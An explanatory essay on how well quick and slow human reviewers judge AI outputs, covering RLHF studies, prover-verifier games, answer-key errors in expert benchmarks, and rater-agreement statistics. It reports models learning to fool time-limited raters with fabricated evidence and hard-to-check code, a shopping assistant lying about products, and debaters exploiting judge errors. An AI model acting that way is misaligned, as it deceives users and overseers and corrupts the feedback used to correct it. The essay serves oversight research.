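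The researchers tried two reward models when training for the reading task. One was specific to the task and was trained on verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate experiments. The other was general and was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

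None of the training feedback came from the three-minute raters. Khan and colleagues' judges had no time limit, but they hadn't read the story. The experiment tests whether a model trained on flawed feedback also misleads quick raters who had no part in the training.

### More approval, but not more right answers

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had people judge the models' answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and they saw the passage, two options and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

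| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raters' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

In all three experiments, the trained models made about as many mistakes as before, so training can't simply have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtler ones.

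The raters' 58.5% error rate is worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. If about half of the answers were right, raters must have approved roughly 65% of the wrong answers and only 48% of the right ones. One possible reason is that each wrong option was the one that had tempted the most people in QuALITY's tests of the question.

The false positive rates come from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, about 100 per experiment. If each answer got one verdict, the 24-point rise for the task-specific reward has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 38 points. Between 71% and 76% of the reading raters made more errors with the trained model, as did nine of the ten programming raters. But ten is a small group, and the programming result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

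### What the raters missed

After training, the reading model invented evidence more convincingly. One question asked how redirecting money to open-access journals would affect publishers. The trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as proof that the answer was correct. The untrained model also made up evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other.

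The programming raters mostly relied on their own three to five tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was clearly organised and raters could easily find the error. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to check by reading.

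### Would more time have helped?

The reading raters used their full three minutes on average. The programming raters spent 540 of their 600 seconds on the untrained model's programs and 558 on the trained model's. Many debate judges stopped well before their limit, but most of the reading and programming raters seem to have run out of time, so the limits probably affected their verdicts.

Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong outputs more convincing to quick raters. But they did not have anyone judge the same outputs without a time limit, so their study doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the errors.

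QuALITY's answer key doesn't show what a slow reviewer would conclude, because its untimed readers worked from the passage alone. A slow reviewer would also read the model's argument, and might believe it. For programs, the full tests show what better tests would catch, which may be quite different from what a student would find in an extra hour.

The first row of the next table gives the measured false positive rates for the task-specific reward. The other two rows are invented results for raters with no limit.

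| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three minutes (measured) | 41% | 65% | 24 |
| No limit, first possibility | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| No limit, second possibility | 20% | 44% | 24 |

If the first possibility is right, the developer can solve most of the problem by paying for longer sessions. If the second is right, raters catch more errors from both models in longer sessions, but training still makes wrong answers 24 points more convincing. The developer might then do better to have raters answer the question themselves before seeing the model's argument.

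Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of error. A rater can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the passage for it. A genuine quotation taken out of context is harder to catch, because the rater has to read on and find the lines that contradict it.

At 18 minutes per verdict, an untimed arm judging both models' answers to 200 reading questions would have taken 120 hours. The whole study took 150 hours.

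Wen and colleagues also trained on the oracle reward and had people judge the results for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the stand-ins. So feedback based on slow reading or full testing seems to produce fewer misleading outputs, whether or not slow reviewers could catch the ones that other training produces.

Developers also have reason not to rely on spot checks. Normally, a developer can read a few outputs and tell when a model has learned to score well without doing the task. But a developer who spends three minutes on each output is a quick rater too. At the rates for the general reward, such a developer would notice about 11 of 20 wrong answers before RLHF and only 6 afterwards, and might conclude that the model had become more accurate.

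### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models for reading were never given the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, because the code cut the text off at 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

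A model that can't know the answer can only raise its reward by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it probably doesn't explain everything about the original result.

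The original researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes. It is reasonable to simulate that limit, but the original paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the story. A developer who noticed the missing story would presumably supply it.

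Quick raters did approve more wrong answers after training, and the critique doesn't undermine that finding. But it makes the reading experiments weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critique weakens the programming experiment less. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

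Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their corrected model's remaining errors are. Even if raters approved 70% of those errors, approved errors would make up about 20% of all its answers. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and raters approved 47% of those, so approved errors made up 24% of all answers. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, could therefore rise sharply while users received fewer convincing errors.

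The same may be true of today's models, which are far more capable than any of these. Training rewards them less for persuasion on questions they can answer correctly. But it would reward sounding right as much as before on tasks that they often fail and that raters can't judge in a few minutes.

### Solutions that get harder to check without anyone to please

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. At first they rewarded only a correct final answer, which a program checked. No human ratings were involved, so the training did not reward persuading anyone. The solutions still became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still mostly right.

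In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 verdicts. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 190 words in 45 seconds, so the contractors may not have finished the longer solutions. More time would help them finish, but it would help less with solutions that make no sense.

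Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between a large model, called the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it plays a helpful role, and with wrong solutions when it plays a "sneaky" one. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick is less likely to work twice.

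After several rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also solved more problems than at the start, but OpenAI reports that its gain was only half that from training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the accuracy from training for correct answers alone at 80%, which implies that the starting model solved about 40% of problems.

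Kirchner and colleagues also report that contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds. The decline was measured in a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. In the same pilot, the contractors judged solutions from a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is the closest match to training on approval. Their accuracy on those solutions did not change significantly, but the pilot is too weak to settle either point.

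This study has no untimed arm either, and adding one might have produced confusing results. The contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the gold label recorded only whether the final answer was right. If two arithmetic mistakes cancelled out, a contractor with an hour might notice both, reject the solution and be marked wrong, while one who only glanced at the answer and accepted it would be marked right.

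Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. With small models, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's and only 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so we don't know whether a quick rater would find them easier to judge.

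### Training with what quick raters miss

Developers can also measure which errors quick raters overlook and penalise those more heavily. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers check each statement about an image, giving each person 20 seconds. When the model gives a wrong answer, it receives an extra penalty proportional to the share of people who failed to judge the item correctly. The extra penalty for an error that only one person in five catches is therefore four times as large as for one that four in five catch.

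Across three small models, the new training raised accuracy on the hard-to-check items by 6 to 10 points compared with training for correctness alone. Ten people then judged 100 false descriptions from each version of one model. They caught 70% of the original model's errors and a larger share of the errors that remained after the new training. But every description was false, so anyone who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The method also needs a reliable standard from the start, because nobody can tell what quick raters miss without knowing the right answers.

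Raters sometimes miss an error because its effects haven't appeared yet. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), a shopping assistant learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after a conversation. The customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their actual benefit fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the assistant falsely told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one.

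When the simulated customers learned how the purchase had turned out before they rated the assistant, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues also report better outcomes in a study with real people. The ratings improved because the raters had new information, which extra time alone would not have given them. A reviewer could spend an hour on the conversation about the 8K screen and still miss the false claim, which they could find in a minute by checking the product page.

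## Is slow review the truth or a different judge?

When a slow reviewer overturns a quick rating, the quick rater may have missed something, the slow reviewer may be wrong, or perhaps neither made a mistake because they were judging different things.

Suppose an AI system writes a report on a company's sales. If two reviewers disagree about whether the total is correct, one of them is wrong, however long they took. But they may disagree about the layout without either being wrong. Anyone who uses slow review as a standard needs to know how often slow reviewers misjudge the total, and whether taking longer changes what people want from the layout.

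### Mistakes in expert answer keys

Specialists make mistakes even when they write both the question and the answer and have as long as they like. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from academics and other experts to test AI systems. Each writer supplied an answer and a rationale explaining why it was right. Other experts reviewed the questions, but they didn't have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. The answer key therefore combines the writer's slow judgment with a fairly quick check by someone else.

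The organisers audited two samples of 200 questions. They had students from leading American universities solve the questions in full, and then the organisers, writers and auditors discussed any disputed answers until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or repaired questions with faults like those they had found. After the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

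FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, got a higher figure for chemistry and biology. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research, and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and too reactive to count as noble.

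Phan and colleagues then had several experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the disagreement rate at about 18%. If they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. So on roughly 7% of the questions, an expert objected but other reviewers didn't uphold the objection. In several cases one reviewer knew something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. The organisers also note that some answers come from the writers' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not be able to confirm.

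Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 25%.

The largest revision so far covers the whole exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, answer and rationale. They also had several AI models attempt each question eight times to check their answers against the key. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. For the revisions, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group made the final decision.

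Many of the revisions counted in these totals changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect how a model is scored, so more than 668 answers may have been right. The models' results give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affect scoring. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on text questions where the revisers had changed the question or the answer, and by 9.95 points on all text questions. If the whole gain came from the corrected questions, they make up about 26% of the text questions (9.95 / 38.0). The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models.

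| Reviewers | Questions | Share with a disputed or faulty item |
|---|---|---:|
| Phan and colleagues | 200, all subjects | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text questions | About 26% |

The 26% includes questions that had the right answer but needed repairs to their wording or formatting, so the share of wrong answers is lower. Still, each of these reviews found faults in at least 15% of the questions.

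### Why hard questions attract wrong answers

The organisers of the exam sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading AI models failed it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, from more than 70,000 attempts. Like the selection of QuALITY's hard questions, the filter favours questions with a wrong answer in the key.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer key. Models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so 190 of those pass the filter. All 50 questions with a wrong key also pass, if no model happens to give the same wrong answer. The writers were wrong on only 5% of the questions they submitted, but 50 of the 240 that pass, or 21%, have a wrong key.

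The results in *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation. After the corrections, Grok 4.1 got 43% of the revised questions right but, judging from its overall score, only about 24% of the others. All seven models did at least as well on the revised questions as on the rest. Some of these questions probably looked hard only because their official answers were wrong.

The revisers may instead have deferred to the models. They could see the models' answers, and an unsure expert may be tempted to adopt an answer that several models agree on. Zhai and colleagues say that the experts treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence, but the study had no comparison group of experts who worked without seeing those answers. The questions left as uncertain may also contain more wrong answers, which would lower the models' scores on the rest.

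The audits show that experts with plenty of time can be wrong often enough to matter, at least on questions chosen because models failed them. They don't give an error rate for slow review in general, since an ordinary user's question about a train timetable, for example, would be much easier to check.

### When an answer key hides a second question

Some of the disputed answers are not clearly wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines a physics question about how much stress a material can take before it fails from repeated loading. Solving it requires a maximum number of loading cycles, which the question doesn't give. The answer key used ten million, but one million is just as standard. A physicist who chose one million would get a different answer without making a mistake, and spending another hour on the question would not help.

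A correction can also replace one reading of a question with another. One computing question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the main model then accepts or rejects. The question asked how often the main model would accept the drafted words if both models were the same. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because the hardware rounds numbers differently when drafting and when checking. The revisers changed this to exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. Zhai and colleagues count the original answer as an error, but an engineer who has measured the rate on a real machine might reasonably disagree.

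Reviewers could also reach a verdict more often in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that failed the first stage of review, reviewers judged 36.8% of the maths answers wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they found almost no clear errors in the rationales but called about three quarters of the rationales uncertain. This difference is partly due to policy, because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in fields where they thought reviewers could settle what was correct.

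### How often do unhurried experts agree?

Much professional work has no answer key, so researchers can only measure how often experts agree. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

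If they had both tossed coins, they would have agreed 50% of the time. Whether 71% is good depends on why they disagreed. Suppose that one piece of work is always objectively better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82, so on this assumption each expert is right 82% of the time.

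Suppose instead that experts never make mistakes but have different preferences. If everyone prefers the same piece of work in 42% of the comparisons, and opinion is evenly divided in the other 58%, two experts will also agree 71% of the time (42% + half of 58%). In this case, neither expert is wrong when they disagree.

Two experts per comparison are too few to tell these two possibilities apart, but a study with more experts could. With ten experts per comparison, votes would split 5–5 or 6–4 on about 8% of comparisons if experts differed only through independent mistakes, but on about 38% if they were evenly divided on 58% of the comparisons. Both causes probably contribute, since a professional can overlook a wrong figure and also have a preference about layout.

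Experts also disagree with decisions in their own field for reasons that have little to do with facts. For example, METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their projects had already merged.

### Six minutes per research proposal

Some judgments are about facts that nobody knows yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system can attack the software that monitors it more successfully if it can observe how that software behaves. Whether the project would produce a useful result is partly a factual matter, but someone would have to do the research to find out.

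The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or six minutes of scoring and four of discussion per proposal. In a comment on the forum version of *TASTE*, a reader doubted that the resources provided were enough for a considered opinion. That doubt seems fair, especially if a proposal relies on a method that a researcher would have to look up.

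Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals for the same prompt matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that this rose to 68% after discussion, when they counted only judgments in which a researcher had strong confidence. Without that filter, discussion didn't help, and agreement with researchers from the other pair went from 53% to 49%. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

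The researchers disagreed partly because some of them had misread a proposal, a mistake a colleague could point out in a minute. They also disagreed about whether particular techniques would work. Discussion may have led the members of each pair to agree on these questions without bringing the two pairs closer together.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the gold label. They also limited how often the same proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well an expert would do on these, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. The higher-scoring proposal matched the gold label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored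 both proposals, agreement was 83%.

These figures apply only to unusually clear cases. If the researchers shared the work evenly, each scored 54 proposals, which makes 1,431 possible pairs per person and about 14,000 in total. Only 166 of those pairs passed the filters for confidence and score difference. For a typical pair, it would be better to ask several experts than one, since any one expert's preference is a poor guide to what the others think.

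Baig and colleagues use human judgment as the ground truth because they have no better standard for such tasks, and they look for cases where people agree. This is a sensible way to test whether AI systems can predict researchers' opinions. But it doesn't show which proposals would have led to good research, and a model would lose points for detecting a flaw that all ten researchers had missed.

### Agreement and accuracy

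Social scientists call a measurement reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to the human ratings that developers use to check automated judges of text. Random mistakes make these ratings less reliable, while systematic mistakes make them less valid. Raters who all make the same systematic mistake can still agree perfectly.

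The question judges are asked may also change without anyone noticing. The original raters for SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, assessed fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues found that later researchers gave AI judges different definitions of fluency, or none at all. Some also had the AI judges score each summary separately, whereas the human raters had compared five at a time. An AI judge that disagrees with the human ratings may be correctly applying a different definition.

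The same can happen when a developer gives slow reviewers a more detailed form than quick raters. A quick rater asked to choose the better summary may pick the one that is easier to understand. A slow reviewer who scores accuracy, coverage and grammar separately may prefer the other, because the form has no score for ease of understanding.

### When explaining a judgment changes it

Asking people to think harder can change their preferences. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for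 those who had.

Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to whatever is easiest to put into words. A student might write that a jam is chunky, then rate it lower for that, even though the chunkiness had hardly affected how much they enjoyed it.

In their second experiment, students chose between college courses. As in the first, those who analysed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less well. So did those who had to consider every attribute of every course, which seems to have made the courses look more alike. Developers who give reviewers a long list of criteria may have the same problem, since an answer with one serious flaw can still score well on the other criteria.

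Later studies found a similar effect in some tasks but not in others. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported in 1999 that basketball fans who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners of college games than fans who didn't. The picks could be checked against the results of the games, so the fans who analysed their reasons were less accurate and had not merely changed their preferences. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

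Slow reviewers of AI outputs often have to write a justification. This probably helps when they check a calculation, because they have to go through the steps. But when they judge a joke or a poem, it could lead them to reward features that are easy to describe, such as a regular rhyme scheme.

These experiments don't show that extra time itself makes judgments worse. The students who didn't explain their preferences also had a writing task, so the groups differed mainly in what they were thinking about. The experts' ranking, which served as the standard, came from trained tasters who had analysed the jams in detail, so careful analysis may work well for people who know which features matter.

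### The case for reflection as the goal

A rater reads part of a story for three minutes and approves an answer about it. She then reads the rest, finds the line that refutes the answer, and changes her verdict. She would almost certainly call her first verdict a mistake, and if she could choose which verdict to train an AI system on, she would choose the later one.

There is a strong argument for slow review even without an external fact to check answers against. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argues that AI systems should learn the answers people would give after careful reflection. People's immediate answers often suffer from bias or missing knowledge, and Irving and Askell hope that methods such as debate can bring a judge's answer closer to the reflective one. Paul Christiano's *Approval-directed agents* (2014) similarly proposes an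 AI system that takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length.

On this view, what a person says after an hour is only evidence of what they would say after thinking for as long as they wanted. So a slow reviewer can be wrong even about a matter of taste. Someone who rejects a poem because they misread its last line has made a mistake by their own standards, and would correct it if someone pointed it out.

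The argument is weaker when the slow reviewer is a different person, as in almost all studies that compare quick and slow verdicts. The rater who finds the missing line is correcting herself, but a specialist who spends an hour on the same answer and prefers a more technical explanation may tell us little about what the rater would want after an hour's thought. To find out, researchers would have to give the original raters more time, then compare their later verdicts with their earlier ones and with the specialist's.

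People may also reach different conclusions depending on how they reflect. A reviewer who starts by listing an essay's factual errors may never come to like it, while one who starts with its argument may forgive a wrong date. If both are still satisfied with their verdicts after several hours, reflection may not lead to a single answer that an AI system could learn. A developer can still respect both preferences, for instance by letting users choose between a detailed and a brief answer.

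### Errors that extra time leaves in place

Reflection can't correct a mistaken belief if the reviewer never comes across a reason to doubt it. A doctor who learned an outdated treatment and has no access to recent guidelines will probably judge an AI system's answer the same way after an hour alone with it as after five minutes.

Consulting more reviewers can make this worse. Suppose 60% of the doctors who might review an answer share the outdated belief. A single doctor picked at random is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 doctors is right only 25% of the time. With 101 doctors, the majority is almost always wrong. A developer therefore learns little from a unanimous slow panel unless its members could have found out that they were mistaken.

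Systematic errors are particularly dangerous when AI systems learn from the verdicts. Suppose slow reviewers are right about 98% of answers, but nearly always accept claims that cite a certain discredited medical journal. In ordinary use, this might rarely matter. But a model rewarded for their approval could learn to cite that journal whenever it makes a doubtful claim, and the reviewers' error rate would then rise well above 2%.

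Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. A more diverse jury might help, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. In the example of the doctors, adding a few who trained more recently would help more than adding a hundred from the same generation.

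Experiments give some support to this idea, but also suggest that it matters how judges reach a decision. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. In like-minded panels that discussed the answer, a lone judge who started with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. In diverse panels the pattern was reversed. This suggests that a developer should collect reviewers' verdicts before they confer, and record any later changes.

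### Should the judge read as quickly as the user?

Most people don't spend an hour on an AI system's answer. Suppose an answer about a painkiller gives the correct adult dose in its first line and mentions in its fifth paragraph that people with liver disease should take less. A slow reviewer reads the whole answer and marks it accurate and complete. But a user with liver disease who reads only the first line may take too much.

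In this case, the quick rater's experience is part of what the developer needs to know. The slow reviewer has already read the warning, so they can't easily judge what a hurried reader would miss. If quick raters prefer a version with the warning at the top, the slow reviewer shouldn't overrule them.

Quick ratings aren't necessarily the right standard for everything that people read quickly. If the dose in the first line were wrong, the answer would harm users no matter how much they liked it. People often read quickly because they expect someone else to have checked the facts, as they do with the label on a medicine bottle.

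A developer could combine quick reading with slow review by having people read the answer at their usual speed and write down what they would do. A pharmacist with plenty of time could then judge whether that would be safe. The first step tests what the answer communicates, and the second tests whether that message is right.

### Checking disagreements against independent evidence

When quick and slow verdicts differ on a factual question, the best test is evidence that doesn't depend on either judge. Suppose quick raters and slow reviewers disagree on 100 answers, and an independent check supports the slow reviewers on 90 of them. That would be a good reason to prefer slow review for similar questions. If the check supported them on only 55, slow review would be changing verdicts without making them much more accurate.

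The check should also cover a random sample of the answers both judges agree on, because even a careful reviewer can miss a lot, as the slow pathologist in CAMELYON16 did.

A check that looks independent may rely on the same source as the answer it checks. If the writer of an exam question took the answer from a textbook, and an auditor confirms it in the same textbook, neither would catch a misprint there. A new measurement, or a second source that didn't rely on the first, would be better evidence.

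Researchers can't check a judgment of overall quality directly, but they can often check claims it relies on. For example, a reviewer may prefer one financial report to another because they think the other overstates profits. Researchers can recalculate the profits, and if the reviewer was wrong about them, the preference deserves less weight.

### Do people converge as they take longer?

If people disagree because of careless mistakes, extra time should bring their verdicts closer together. If they disagree because they want different things, extra time should make each person more consistent but leave them divided. Researchers can test this by asking the same people to judge some outputs again several weeks later, when they are unlikely to remember their first verdicts.

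The following percentages are invented. They assume that a reviewer who makes a random slip is equally likely to do so on any output.

| How often two verdicts match | Three minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same reviewer, several weeks apart | 65% | 95% |
| Two reviewers with the same aims | 65% | 95% |
| Two reviewers with different aims | 53% | 60% |

In the last row, the extra time almost eliminates careless mistakes but raises agreement between reviewers by only seven points. A study that measured only each reviewer's consistency would find a 30-point improvement and might conclude that reviewers were approaching the truth. If it measured only agreement between reviewers, it might conclude that the hour was wasted, even though each reviewer now had a much clearer idea of their own preferences.

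Convergence is weaker evidence if the reviewers talked to each other or earned a bonus for matching the majority. It can also be temporary. Every untimed reader of QuALITY agreed on the answers to the questions that Michael and colleagues used for their debates, yet people who later searched the stories for evidence doubted some of those answers. So it would be useful to give some reviewers far more time than the standard requires. If their verdicts match those of reviewers who had an hour, an hour is probably enough.

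### Do quick raters accept the reasons?

A simple way to find out why a quick rater and a slow reviewer disagree is to show the rater the reviewer's reasons. Suppose the rater approved an answer about a story, and the reviewer rejected it because of a line near the end. If the rater reads that line and says, "I missed that," the slow verdict was very likely a correction. If the rater says the line is irrelevant, the disagreement needs closer examination.

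The rater might also accept the point but keep the original preference, for instance because a friendly reply with a small error still seems better than a rude but accurate one. The two then agree about the facts but disagree about how much the error matters. The developer has to settle that disagreement by deciding what the ratings are for.

People can also accept bad reasons, especially from someone they regard as an expert. To measure this, researchers could plant errors in some outputs and leave others correct, then show quick raters a persuasive objection to each. Suppose raters change their verdict in response to 90% of the valid objections and 70% of the invalid ones. If both kinds are equally common, only 56% of the objections that change a rater's mind are valid (90 / 160), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If raters accept only 10% of the invalid objections, the figure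 is 90%.

Objections that a rater can check will probably do better on this test. A rater can look up a quoted line in the story and read the sentences around it, but can do little with a specialist's assurance that the answer "misses the deeper meaning". Slow reviewers should therefore record the evidence for their verdicts, so that someone with three minutes can check what changed the reviewer's mind.

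## How does error in the slow verdict distort the result?

Suppose quick raters misjudge 30% of a model's outputs and slow reviewers misjudge 10%. A study that scores the quick raters against the slow reviewers could report an error rate of 20%, 34% or 40%, depending on how often the two groups make the same mistakes.

### From two error rates to one disagreement rate

Each judge accepts or rejects each output. Let f be the quick rater's true error rate, s the slow reviewer's true error rate, and c the share of all outputs that both get wrong. If both are wrong about an output, they give the same verdict, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The quick rater alone is wrong on f − c of the outputs, and the slow reviewer alone on s − c. The disagreement rate d is therefore:

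d = f + s − 2c

A study that treats slow review as the truth reports d as the quick rater's error rate.

The errors are independent if the quick rater is equally likely to be wrong about an output whether the slow reviewer is right or wrong about it. In that case, c = fs, or 3% in the example.

| Slow errors that the quick rater shares | c | Reported error rate (true rate 30%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 40% |
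| 30%, as with independent errors | 3% | 34% |
| Half | 5% | 30% |
| All | 10% | 20% |

An error by the slow reviewer raises the quick rater's reported error rate if the quick rater doesn't share it, and lowers the rate if the quick rater does. These effects cancel out only if the quick rater shares exactly half of the slow reviewer's errors. If the quick rater shares more than half, the reported rate is too low.

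The formula works only for verdicts with two possible values. On a question with four options, two people can both be wrong and still disagree.

Medical researchers call this distortion gold standard bias. It also prevents a study from finding that a test is better than its reference standard. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives an example in which the reference is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test could be right 80% of the time or 100%. Likewise, if a slow reviewer is right about 90% of outputs, a quick rater who disagrees with the reviewer on 10% of them might have made no mistakes.

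### Correcting for the slow reviewer's errors

If the errors are independent and s is known, we can replace c with fs and solve for the quick rater's true error rate:

f = (d − s) / (1 − 2s)

A disagreement rate of 34% and a slow error rate of 10% give 0.24 / 0.8, or 30%, which is correct. This formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the general version for studies that use AI systems as judges.

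The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the quick rater's and slow reviewer's errors aren't independent. If the quick rater makes every error the slow reviewer makes, the study reports an error rate of 20% and the correction lowers it to 12.5%, although the true rate is still 30%. The formula subtracts the disagreements that the slow reviewer's errors would have caused if the errors were independent, but shared errors cause no disagreements.

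If d is smaller than s, the corrected error rate is negative, which is impossible for a true rate. Independent errors can produce this only through chance variation in a small sample, so a negative result suggests that the judges share errors or that the assumed s is too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an AI judge found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions. The general formula gave a corrected count of zero or less, but human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Researchers can replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but in a study of quick raters this would hide a useful warning.

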